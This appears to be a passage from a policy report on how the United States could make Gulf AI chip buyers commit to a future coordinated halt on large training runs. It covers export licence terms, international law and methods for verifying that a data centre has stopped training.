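Samsung makes memory chips in the Chinese city of Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian. When BIS restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave the two South Korean companies a one-year authorisation to keep supplying these factories with it. In October 2023 BIS replaced this with an open-ended approval for the named factories under its validated end-user programme. It later opened the programme to data centres.

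On 29 August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the approvals on 31 December. It did not accuse either company of breaking the terms. The Commerce Department described the approvals as a loophole that put American manufacturers at a disadvantage. BIS said it intended to grant licences to keep the existing factories running, but not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. On 30 December, Reuters reported that the United States had granted both companies annual approvals for 2026.

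BIS needed nobody's consent to make this change because the approvals were permissions under American regulations. The 2009 nuclear agreement, by contrast, is between governments, and neither can amend it alone. G42's licence-free status is also a permission under American regulations, so if G42 kept training during a halt, BIS could withdraw that status and then refuse to license new chips.

The withdrawal did not require the companies to remove or switch off installed equipment, but it threatened them because chip factories constantly need spare parts, maintenance and new tools. A data centre depends less on its supplier from day to day. Chips fail and need replacing, but a cluster of 35,000 GB300s that lost its supply of new chips could still finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Cutting off supply could therefore slow a recipient's growth during a long halt, but it would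 do little to stop a run already under way.

The decision may also make it harder to obtain promises from buyers in the future. Samsung and SK Hynix had kept investing in their Chinese factories under American permissions, and an open-ended approval became a yearly one within about two years. A Gulf buyer that knows this history has good reason to ask for binding supply terms before it accepts new obligations. The United States gave the UAE a promise of that kind in 2009, when it undertook to help ensure the country's supply of nuclear fuel.

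### Why a known ban is easier to accept than a later duty

A buyer can estimate what it would give up under a ban if it knows the terms. In 2009 the UAE could compare the price of imported fuel with the cost of building its own enrichment plant. A company asked to obey any halt that governments later declare can't make such a calculation, because the same commitment could require very different sacrifices.

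A promise to obey "a coordinated halt" would commit G42 to either a six-month ban on training runs of 10^27 FLOP or a ten-year ban starting at 10^24 FLOP. If G42 used all 35,000 of its approved GB300s for training, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 331 days on the assumptions used earlier. The six-month ban would affect it little, since it could spend those months training smaller models. The ten-year ban would rule out runs that the same chips could finish in eight hours, ending G42's work on large models for as long as the chips lasted.

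The 2009 agreement between the United States and the UAE suggests that not knowing what a clause would require matters more to a recipient than not knowing when it would be invoked. The UAE accepted that fissionable material could be removed in exceptional circumstances and let Washington judge when those circumstances existed. But it knew what the United States could take, where the material could go and when the UAE would be paid. A halt clause could likewise set, at signature, the size of the banned training runs and the maximum length of a halt, leaving open only whether and when governments would invoke it. A recipient could then estimate the worst case.

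If governments fix the clause's content early, they could set the wrong computation threshold. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a threshold that covers the most dangerous models in 2026 may miss them in 2030. Governments would then want to lower it, but if the clause followed the nuclear agreement, the buyer would have to consent. South Korea's record gives little reason to expect a buyer to volunteer for tighter limits.

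A halt that Washington could impose on the Gulf alone would also look to the buyer like protection for American companies, which compete with G42 and Humain. The US government addressed a similar suspicion in the Agreed Minute to the nuclear agreement, where it promised not to seek commercial or economic advantage by withholding its consent to activities such as reprocessing.

One advantage of a coordinated halt over the nuclear bargain is that it would also bind the supplier. The UAE gave up enrichment while the United States kept its own enrichment plants, but under a coordinated halt American developers would have to stop too. This would hold only if the clause took effect when the United States joined the halt, and if the UAE could check that American companies were complying.

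## How could a promise to join a later halt be written into these arrangements?

Washington could put a halt clause in any of five places: a licence condition, the UAE's approved-entity list, a new end-use control, an agreement between governments or a contract between companies. A licence condition would be the quickest for Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and in the UAE officials could add the clause when G42's approval comes up for renewal in April 2027. But neither would bind a Gulf government, and a later administration could drop either one. An agreement between governments could cover every chip in the recipient country, but it would take the longest to negotiate.

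Wherever the clause appears, it must define in advance what a halt would require. The published halt proposals are the best guide to those requirements.

### What the halt proposals ask of countries that host chips

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects a catastrophe if developers use present methods to build AI far more capable than humans. The draft still seems to be current, since MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the same text.

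*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Models that already existed when the agreement took effect could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. On the assumptions used earlier, a Gulf data centre with 35,000 GB300s would perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so it would pass the approval threshold in under five minutes.

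Admitting Chinese inspectors would conflict with current American terms. The 2024 licence for Microsoft's UAE site reportedly barred Chinese government personnel, and a Gulf operator under a similar condition could not let them in. Washington would have to relax these conditions before a halt on this model could work in the Gulf.

The draft would also put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s on a register. Measured by TPP, five GB300s exceed that threshold, so a single rack of 72 would count. Within 120 days, member states would have to report the location, type and quantity of these chips and move them into declared sites, though the owners would keep them. Members would then update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body.

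A Gulf state that stayed outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial whenever it tried to buy more chips. The draft also covers chips the state already has, because only members may own or operate hardware that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. If an outsider started dangerous training, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks, seize chips or attack data centres. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and either remove its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

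The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join, because chips outside the coalition make unmonitored training easier. It expects trade with the United States and China to persuade most of these countries. It also notes that chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would become less important. This would take years if the outsider were a Gulf state that had just received 100,000 new chips.

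Several other proposals link access to chips with compliance:

- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement". Its members would restrict large chip exports to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. The agency would try to make large training runs safe, not to stop them.
- *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency that agrees limits on computation with the signatories and can lower them later. The limits would have legal force in the signatory countries, and countries that did not sign would lose access to high-end hardware.
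- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would punish violations with fines, suspended export privileges and the loss of services such as firmware updates.
- *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would have manufacturers build tamper-resistant modules into their chips so that governments could audit them, and would give the manufacturers wider markets in return.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that shared export controls are hard to protect against a country that later decides to break them.

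None of these proposals addresses the Gulf agreements, and no published proposal found so far would make a particular chip sale conditional on joining a later halt. The Secure Chips Agreement comes closest, but it assumes the agency and its safeguards already exist. A halt clause would have to work before governments had agreed on either.

### What the clause would have to settle

The hardest choice is who can declare a halt. If Washington could do so alone, G42 would have no guarantee that its American competitors would stop too. MIRI's draft gives control to an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. A clause could work without a new body if it depended on a fact both sides can check, such as whether the United States and China have each banned large training runs on their own territory. This would reassure the recipient, but the clause would not take effect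 if the United States agreed to a halt with its allies and without China.

The size of the banned runs is hard to specify because a fixed number becomes outdated. MIRI's draft cites a historical trend in which developers need about three times less computation each year to reach a given level of capability. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that suited 2027 would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 by 2030 to cover equally capable models. Governments could write this decline into the clause, so that the recipient would know the lowest possible threshold for every year when it signed and nobody would have to reopen the agreement. The trend is only an average, though, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have saved as much computation as about two years of the trend.

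Almost every proposal would let data centres keep running existing models, which is probably essential for a Gulf company that earns its income from cloud customers. But running and training are hard to separate in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts its weights based on the results. Most of the computation may go into the attempts, so if the clause counted only the adjustments, a developer could do a very large training run that was classed as small.

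MIRI's draft allows its technical body to exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A Gulf government might also want an exemption for national security. That would leave a large gap in the UAE, where the armed forces and other government agencies can buy advanced AI chips without a licence. The draft allows less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites but still applies the training limit to them. A Gulf clause should do the same. If the clause started with a fairly high threshold, it might not need exemptions for ordinary scientific work.

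The clause also needs an end date. MIRI's draft has no time limit, which few buyers would accept in a chip contract. A two-year limit would still cover much of the chips' useful life, which the draft puts at a few years. A longer halt would need the recipient's consent, which Washington could ask for when the recipient wanted its next generation of chips.

Reporting has to begin before a halt does. Otherwise nobody would know how much computation had already gone into a model when governments declared the halt.

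### A model clause

The following text is the author's own illustration. No Gulf deal is known to contain anything like it.

> 1. A halt begins when the United States notifies the Recipient in writing that it and China have each banned AI training runs above a stated size on their own territory, under a published agreement between them.
> 2. During a halt, the Recipient shall not use the Chips, or allow anyone else to use them, for a training run above the limit. The limit is the size stated in that agreement or the floor, whichever is higher. The floor is 10^26 FLOP in 2027 and falls by two-thirds on 1 January each year after that.
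> 3. All computation used to train a model counts towards the limit, whenever and wherever it took place, including computation used to generate training data. The Recipient shall keep records of it from the day the Chips arrive.
> 4. Within 24 hours of the notice, the Recipient shall stop every run above the limit. Within seven days, it shall report the size of each run, its owner and the location of the weights. It shall not pass the weights to anyone for further training.
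> 5. The Recipient may continue to run models and to train models below the limit.
> 6. The Recipient's duties end when the United States or China lifts its ban, or after 24 months, unless the Recipient agrees in writing to extend them.
> 7. This clause also binds the Recipient's affiliates and anyone who later acquires the Chips. It continues to apply after any licence or approval for the Chips ends.

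### Testing the clause on a site in mid-run

Suppose a Gulf company has used all 35,000 of its GB300s for 60 days on a run planned at 5 × 10^26 FLOP when the notice arrives in 2027. The run has completed about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 36 per cent of the total. The US–China agreement sets its threshold at 10^24 FLOP, but the floor of 10^26 applies because it is higher. The run has already passed that floor, so the company must stop.

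In the 24 hours allowed, the site could add only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to this run, or 0.6 per cent of the total. But that is three times the size at which the US–China agreement bans a run. Developers save copies of their weights regularly during training, so the company could probably stop within an hour and lose little work. A shorter deadline might still be unreasonable if the site had to verify the notice and warn customers.

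Counting earlier computation matters a lot, because otherwise the company could train for another 33 days after the notice and end up with a model trained on 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If the notice had arrived on day 20 instead, the run would have used only 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company could shorten its plan and continue for another 13 days, up to the limit. That is acceptable because the clause would also let it train a new model of that size from scratch.

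A recipient would probably see the halt coming. Governments might take months to negotiate an agreement, and MIRI's draft allows 120 days just to register and move the chips, during which this site could perform 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. To discourage a rush to train before the halt, the clause could let governments count toward the limit all computation after the date they announced the start of negotiations. The company could then not lawfully continue training any model that went over the limit.

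The test also shows that the clause stops the company from training the unfinished model, but item 5 lets the company run it. The company could sell access to a model far larger than the halt allows anyone to build. It could also use the model to write training data for a smaller one, although item 3 would count the computation involved. Governments that feared the model itself would also need to ban its use, or at least require an evaluation first.

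If a halt applies to a customer's training run, the recipient would have to break its promise to provide computing power. Its rental contracts would need to let it stop a job during a halt and specify who bears the loss. Without these terms, the customer could claim damages, so the recipient should add them before it rents out any chips.

### Five places to put the clause

| Carrier | Whom it would bind | How fast Washington could add or change it | Does it reach installed chips? | Would it outlast a US administration? |
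|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence condition (Saudi Arabia, Qatar) | The exporter, and the recipient if BIS assigns it the condition | Immediately for new licences; doubtful for old ones | Only chips that arrive under a licence with the clause | Only while the chips need a licence and BIS keeps the condition |
| Term of the UAE approved-entity list | G42 and Core42 at renewal; others if BIS changes the rule | Weeks, by amending the rule | Not directly | No guarantee; BIS can change the list at any time |
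| New end-use control | Anyone who holds or supplies covered chips, including US companies | No public consultation needed, but drafting and agency disputes take time | Yes, if BIS's legal theory holds | No guarantee; the next administration could stop enforcing it |
| Agreement between governments | The Gulf state, which would then have to bind its companies and agencies | Slowly, with the other government's consent | Yes, including chips from other suppliers | More likely, though a president could withdraw |
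| Company contract | The companies that sign it | Quickly, if both companies agree; Washington has no direct control | Yes, if the contract says so | Yes, until the contract ends or the companies change it |

BIS could write the model clause into the next licence for Humain or QAI without changing any regulation. The largest opportunity is in Qatar, because BIS has probably not yet written most of the licences there. BIS may have another opportunity with Humain if the company's Vera Rubin order exceeds its current approval. The chips Humain already has would be harder to cover. BIS could make the new licence conditional on Humain applying the clause to all its American chips, which is safer than trying to rewrite the old licence.

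Item 7 is the weak part of this approach. Licence conditions lapse when the goods no longer need a licence, and wording in the condition cannot override that rule. Humain's conditions would lapse if BIS reclassified Saudi Arabia. BIS could guard against this by asking Humain to sign a separate undertaking, or by keeping halt conditions in force when it next amends the regulation.

In the UAE, G42 and Core42 will need a new decision from BIS if they don't become US companies by 6 April 2027. The July rule in the Federal Register attaches no conditions to an approval, so BIS would have to add a sentence that makes approval depend on accepting the halt clause. Alternatively, the Secretary of Commerce could ask for a signed promise before approving. Either would have to happen by early April, and BIS can also extend the approval by notice without requiring the promise.

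A halt condition attached to the list would at first apply only to G42 and Core42, since the UAE's government agencies and the eight US companies have no renewal date. It would also be weak once the chips had arrived, because removing G42 from the list would not stop a training run on them.

A new end-use control could cover all these groups without their consent. BIS could copy the structure of section 744.24, which already requires some data centres to get permission when they change how they use installed chips. The new control would require a licence for training above the limit while a halt was in force. BIS could publish it in advance, to take effect only when a halt began, so that officials would not have to draft a rule during an emergency. The November rule also lets BIS tell companies individually that they need a licence for particular shipments, as WilmerHale explains. A similar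 power in the new control would let BIS notify Gulf operators on the day the halt began.

But BIS can withdraw a control almost as quickly, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule after a change of administration. A control that enforced a halt would be more contentious than the November rule, because it would restrict American companies and friendly governments as well as Chinese firms.

An agreement with a Gulf government could be modeled on the 2009 nuclear agreement and apply to every large training run in the country, whoever made the chips. It could also bind state bodies such as the Technology Innovation Institute. Qatar's government is already a party to its chip deal, so the two sides could add a halt clause without a new framework. The UAE and Saudi partnerships are probably only political commitments, so a halt clause in either would be too, unless the governments made it binding.

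The nuclear agreement has a firmer basis in American law than a chip agreement would, because section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires it. A president who wanted to drop the conditions would therefore have to deal with Congress. No law requires an equivalent agreement for AI chips. A president could sign one on his own authority, and his successor could probably withdraw from it the same way. Congress could make the clause much more durable by requiring a halt commitment for large chip exports.

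The Microsoft–G42 contract doesn't depend on who is president. The companies could add the model clause, but Microsoft might not want to enforce it against a business partner, so the US government would need the right to bring claims itself and veto changes. Arbitration in London is also slow compared with training. Under the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration, which the companies may not have chosen, an emergency arbitrator has up to 14 days after appointment to decide. In that time, a site with 35,000 GB300s could perform 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

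For Qatar, the best arrangement would be a duty to join a halt, written into the agreement between the governments and repeated in each licence so that BIS could act against a company that broke it. The UAE needs a different combination because its largest buyers have no licences. A promise at G42's April renewal could be a first step, but covering government agencies would require an agreement with the UAE government.

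### Can a state accept rules that don't exist yet?

A halt agreement between the United States and China would not by itself bind the UAE. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for other states without their consent. Article 35 adds that an obligation arises only if the parties to the treaty intend to create it and the other state expressly accepts it in writing. For rights, Article 36 presumes that the other state agrees unless it indicates otherwise. The United States has not ratified the convention but regards much of it as customary law.

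A halt clause signed by the UAE government might not count as the written acceptance that Article 35 requires, because the article refers to accepting a particular obligation and the halt agreement might not exist yet in 2027. It would be safer to create the duty in the bilateral agreement itself. The UAE would promise the United States to apply certain limits if a specified event occurred, such as the American and Chinese bans in the model clause. Its obligation would then come from a treaty it had signed, and the later halt would only trigger that obligation.

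A promise to join a later halt works best when the clause already states the limits. If the UAE promised to obey whatever Washington and Beijing later decided, it would be consenting to terms that other governments could rewrite. MIRI's draft agreement would put ordinary members in this position. Amendments take effect when the executive council agrees on them, and other members can only recommend changes. A member that disliked an amendment could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters.

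A Gulf government would find it easier to promise to negotiate about a halt than to promise to join one. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the International Court of Justice held that states with a duty to negotiate must do so meaningfully, which rules out insisting on their own position without considering any change. But in 2018, in a dispute between Bolivia and Chile, the court confirmed that such a duty does not in itself require states to reach an agreement. The UAE could therefore attend every meeting, make reasonable proposals and keep training throughout. A duty to negotiate would be more useful if it came with a temporary pause, for example a ban on new training runs above 10^26 FLOP during the first 90 days of talks.

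States have accepted much more open-ended duties by joining the United Nations. Article 25 of the UN Charter commits members, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, and Article 103 gives their Charter obligations priority over other treaties. The Council has used its power to make general rules as well as to punish individual states. Resolution 1540 (2004), for example, requires every state to adopt laws that keep terrorists and other non-state groups from getting weapons of mass destruction.

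If the UN Security Council ordered a halt, Gulf governments would have to carry it out even if their chip deals contained no halt clause. The Council would first have to find a threat to international peace, and a resolution would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom. These conditions protect states that have agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions, because at least nine governments must agree before a state faces a new duty. A clause that let one American official declare a halt would offer no comparable protection. Governments could also write the clause so that a Council resolution ordering a halt would trigger it, which would bind the recipient company directly as soon as the resolution passed.

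The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harming the ozone layer, offers another model. If its members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind even those that voted against them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country has to ratify. A halt clause could similarly let a group that included the Gulf states lower the FLOP threshold by a vote, but require each government's consent for a ban on running existing models.

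### Would American export law support the condition?

The legal problem depends on how the obligation to halt is created. If Humain accepts it as a licence condition, BIS can argue that Humain agreed to it in exchange for the chips. But if BIS imposes a halt on chips that are already in Riyadh, it needs authority to regulate what a foreign company does with its own property.

The July rule cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises BIS to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of goods within a foreign country. The Act's statement of policy allows controls that protect national security, significantly further American foreign policy or fulfil the country's "declared international obligations". If the United States signed a public halt agreement that required members to restrict chip supplies, BIS could argue that a matching condition carried out a declared obligation.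 BIS could not argue this for a voluntary pact between companies, although the foreign policy purpose might still be enough.

BIS has also treated the training of large models as a security concern. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) notes that under the Diffusion Rule, officials were to presume denial of license applications to export controlled model weights to most destinations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned in May 2025 that it might add a foreign company to the Entity List if the company trained a model for a firm from China or another arms-embargoed country and the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A company can therefore already lose access to American goods because of the models it trains and whom it trains them for.

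These precedents are weaker than they look. The Diffusion Rule did not forbid anyone to train a model, and BIS abandoned it before any court ruled on it. The May 2025 warning concerned particular customers and military uses. A halt would restrict an Emirati hospital's training run as well as one for the Chinese army, because it would be meant to slow AI development as a whole. BIS would have to argue that any sufficiently large run threatened American security, even one by a company Washington had approved as a trustworthy buyer.

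The theory behind section 744.24, that a new use of installed chips counts as a transfer, also fits a halt badly. A company in the middle of a training run when a halt begins is still doing the same work on the same chips for the same customer, so it has not started a new use. BIS would have a better argument about runs that began after the notice, since it could call each new run a change of use.

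Writing the clause before delivery avoids most of this difficulty. If a licence permits training above the limit only while no halt is in force, a company that continues after the notice would be using its chips for something the licence never allowed. BIS would be enforcing a limit on the original sale, which is much closer to the traditional use of export controls. The licence requirement would still have to serve one of the Act's purposes, but courts usually defer to the government's judgement about national security and foreign policy, and the Act limits judicial review.

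A legal challenge to a training ban would be more likely to come from an American company than from a Gulf one. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so G42 and Humain could hardly argue that the ban restricted their speech. OpenAI and Oracle could make that argument, as American operators of the Abu Dhabi campus. They might also argue that a decision of such economic importance needs clearer authority from Congress, as the Supreme Court required of another agency in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Congress's failure to pass the Remote Access Security Act would help them, because BIS had supported that bill to gain power over rented computing.

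The 2018 Act gives BIS power over what leaves the country and what happens to it abroad, but not over a company that trains its own model in Texas with chips it bought there. To stop training at home, the United States would need another law or a binding agreement with each developer. This matters to Gulf buyers because the model clause requires a ban on American territory before the United States can send its notice.

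## Could anyone tell whether a Gulf data centre had stopped training?

At present an outsider probably could not tell unless the operator shared its records. American officials can check where chips are and who rents them. To enforce a halt, they would also need to know what the chips are computing, and no published rule or Gulf promise clearly entitles them to that information. Researchers have built instruments that can recognise training on a single chip, but they have not published a test in a working data centre with thousands of chips.

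An operator could break a halt by training at a site that inspectors know about while reporting that the site only serves users. It could also train on chips that inspectors have lost track of. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats these as separate problems, and the tools American officials have now are better suited to finding missing chips.

### What officials can check now

BIS has an export control officer at the US consulate in Dubai, according to the Commerce Department's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide*. The bureau's July 2026 rule in the Federal Register mentions the officer's presence when explaining why the UAE deserves better treatment. The Dubai office was also responsible for Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Djibouti (BIS 2020). If that is still true, one office covers the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, the three countries that have made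 chip deals.

The officer's main tool is the end-use check, a visit to a foreign company to confirm that it is a reliable buyer and is using American goods as the rules and any licence conditions require. BIS can visit before it grants a licence, or after the goods arrive even if the sale needed no licence. So the officer can still ask to see the chips that G42 has bought without a licence since July. If a company prevents a check, BIS may put it on the Entity List or on the Unverified List of companies whose reliability it could not confirm. But American officials can't force entry in Abu Dhabi, so a visit needs the company's consent and, in practice, the Emirati government's.

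During a visit, the officer could count racks and compare serial numbers with shipping records. A halt could use the same visits to keep a register of chips. They would reveal little about training, because a rack training a model looks the same as one answering users' questions. If the machines were switched off, the officer would know they weren't training, but most halt proposals would let them keep running existing models.

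Customer records are less useful. The records suppliers must keep under the November 2026 rule mainly concern Chinese and other restricted ownership (National Law Review, 2026), so an Emirati company training a model for itself would pass every check. They may also be out of date, since the supplier collects them before shipping. During a halt, officials could still use them to decide which customers to ask about first.

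The contents of the reports that G42 and Humain owe Washington are secret, but the November rule contains a public example of what BIS asks for. American companies can receive advanced AI chips without a licence in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil only if monthly reports list the parties, destination, product, quantity, TPP and date of each transaction. Reports like these would help maintain a register of chips but would not cover what the chips compute. Host governments can ask for more. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A Gulf government could adopt the same requirement, and power data would be much closer to what inspectors need to verify a halt.

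American operators have the best evidence. The software that assigns jobs to chips normally records which customer used which machines and for how long, and the operator watches power and network traffic to keep the site running. OpenAI would know what its own jobs in Abu Dhabi were doing. Oracle would know less about a customer that rented its machines, especially if the customer encrypted its work. Inspectors could use these logs with little change, but governments would have to require operators to keep them and hand them over.

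### Where chip location checks stand

A chip's replies could also show roughly where it is. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is within about 100 kilometres of the server. This could easily show whether a chip was in Abu Dhabi or Shanghai, but not which of two neighbouring buildings it was in.

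The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced AI chips before export. No source found so far shows that Congress has passed it. The November 2026 rule relies on customer checks instead, and law firms' summaries of it mention no requirement that chips report their location.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in, partly by measuring the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer the software first for its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, and to make installation optional. A licence condition could make it compulsory for Humain or QAI. G42 buys without a licence, so BIS would need to ask it to promise to install the software.

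Location checks would help inspectors notice if a recipient moved chips to a secret site during a halt. If a chip stopped replying, inspectors would have a reason to visit. But if Humain kept every chip in its declared building in Riyadh and trained a model there, location checks would not detect the training.

### How training differs from serving users

A large training run keeps thousands of chips close to full power for days or months. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the strain AI puts on power systems, compares this to a large and fairly steady industrial load when measured by the hour. But power can fall to between a fifth and a quarter of its full level within seconds and recover just as quickly. The power needed to serve users varies much less regularly because it depends on their demand.

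Training also makes power use rise and fall about once a second, because the chips compute together and then use less power while they exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter outside the operator's control that measures a whole site at least twice a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

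They then tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. The strongest form of this disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs over a full day. In small experiments on a real chip, disguised training also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. If the lower figure held for large models, the 33 days that 35,000 GB300s need for 10^26 FLOP would become about 64 days. That is a substantial delay, but an operator could accept it during a two-year halt.

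The method has weaknesses that matter for a halt. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, and some data centres may install them anyway to protect the grid. Some large jobs that run models without training them, such as bulk testing, can produce a similar rhythm. Most importantly, a halt might allow training below a limit, as the model clause does. The meter would detect these permitted runs too, but Kimpson and his colleagues acknowledge that it could not show how large they were.

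Measuring total energy does not solve this problem, because the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of computation, depending on the number format and chip settings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that an operator using Nvidia A100s could hide work equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's peak capacity from an energy reading. This analysis assumes that a large training run achieves about that share of peak speed, so an energy total alone could miss a whole run.

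When inspectors could rerun the declared work under known chip settings, the share of compute that could be hidden fell to 5.9 per cent in the best case. Even at that share, if the A100 result also held for the GB300, a site with 35,000 GB300s could hide 10^26 FLOP in a little over seven months.

Sensors on individual chips can detect training more directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Using five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's weights, which doesn't happen when a model is only serving users.

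Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The hardest to detect was training a small add-on to the model while mixing in ordinary serving. Their software detected it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time at first, but adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during an update raised detection to at least 98 per cent. Inspectors would need physical access to use such a probe, and probably a continuous presence at the site.

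Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip but did not need examples of hidden training. He recorded the current during permitted work, and his software flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared serving, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

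That false-alarm rate is excellent for one chip, but if it held for 35,000 chips with a probe each, inspectors would get about 4,000 false alarms an hour, which would be unmanageable. They could instead put probes on a few hundred chips, move the probes without notice, and investigate only when many probes raised an alarm at once. An alarm would still show only that a chip was doing undeclared work. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation.

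An operator could also tamper with the initial recording. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work that set the alarm threshold, the software stopped detecting one kind of hidden run and gave no warning that it had failed. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the system with training runs of their own.

Reinforcement learning would be harder to detect than anything in these tests, because a model attempting tasks physically resembles one serving users. A sensor might detect only the occasional weight updates and miss most of the run.

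### Traffic between chips

Training requires chips to be closely linked, but serving different users doesn't, so heavy traffic among thousands of chips suggests a training run. The start of a run can also be noticeable, because many idle chips begin work at once. During the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, sudden changes in power use across the data centre reached tens of megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an operator could probably disguise such jumps at little cost, for example by adding servers gradually.

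*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. Engineers still have to design suitable taps or find existing ones, and develop reliable ways to analyse the data. The strongest versions would also need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

Inspectors might find it easier to restrict the traffic than to interpret it. One rack of 72 GB300s would need about 44 years to complete 10^26 FLOP under the assumptions used earlier. If inspectors disconnected the fast links between racks and sealed the ports, they could be fairly confident that nobody was doing a training run of that size. The site could still serve any model that fits in one rack.

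Limiting a data centre to slow connections between racks would work badly with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, because one rack could reach that in about 161 days. It would also block larger training runs that the halt permits, and better methods of distributed training could make slow connections fast enough for training. An operator that needed fast links for its legitimate work would probably refuse, so the measure is best suited to a short emergency halt.

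### Checking job records by sampling

Sensors can show that something is wrong, but inspectors would need job records to learn a training run's size and whether the halt permits it. The operator would declare each job, including its code, data, model and the chips it used. Inspectors would pick some jobs at random and rerun parts of them on computers they trusted. If the results didn't match, or the job needed far less computation than declared, they would investigate.

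Suppose the records are divided into units of one rack for one hour. The chance of catching a false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number of reruns)

To complete 10^26 FLOP secretly during a 24-month halt, a site with 35,000 GB300s would have to falsify about 4.5 per cent of its records. Inspectors who reran 65 random units would then have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified record. For a secret run of 10^24 FLOP, the share would fall to 0.045 per cent and inspectors would need about 6,600 reruns, which would take one rack nine months. A halt with a threshold of 10^26 would therefore be much easier to check than one with a threshold of 10^24.

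This calculation assumes that the records cover every chip and that rerunning a job always exposes a false record, which nobody has demonstrated at this scale. The same model can produce slightly different answers when run twice, so inspectors would need to know how much difference to tolerate. They would also need access to customers' data and models, which G42's clients in health care and energy would want to protect. One solution is a small, jointly guarded cluster near the data centre, where inspectors could rerun jobs without removing the files.

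G42's Common Operating Picture could supply some of these records, but G42 runs the system, so inspectors would have to treat its output as G42's own declaration and check it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines sampling with other evidence in six layers:

- security features inside the chips that log their work
- network taps
- sensors such as power meters, combined with reruns of declared work
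- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The researchers, mostly at RAND, think governments could eventually rely on these layers, but that states could probably get around the three technical ones until research makes substantial progress. Governments could start using the other three with relatively little preparation. The 2026 tests on current and power have begun the research needed for the sensor layer, but only with single chips and simulated sites.

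Whistleblowers and interviews may be less effective in the Gulf. Many data-centre engineers there are foreigners whose right to stay depends on their job, so they have a strong reason to keep quiet. They might talk more freely after leaving, so a programme that offered protection and work elsewhere to former staff could be more useful than on-site interviews. A training run of a month or more would also involve many people, and the operator would have to trust all of them to keep it secret.

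### An American-run site compared with one run by G42 or Humain

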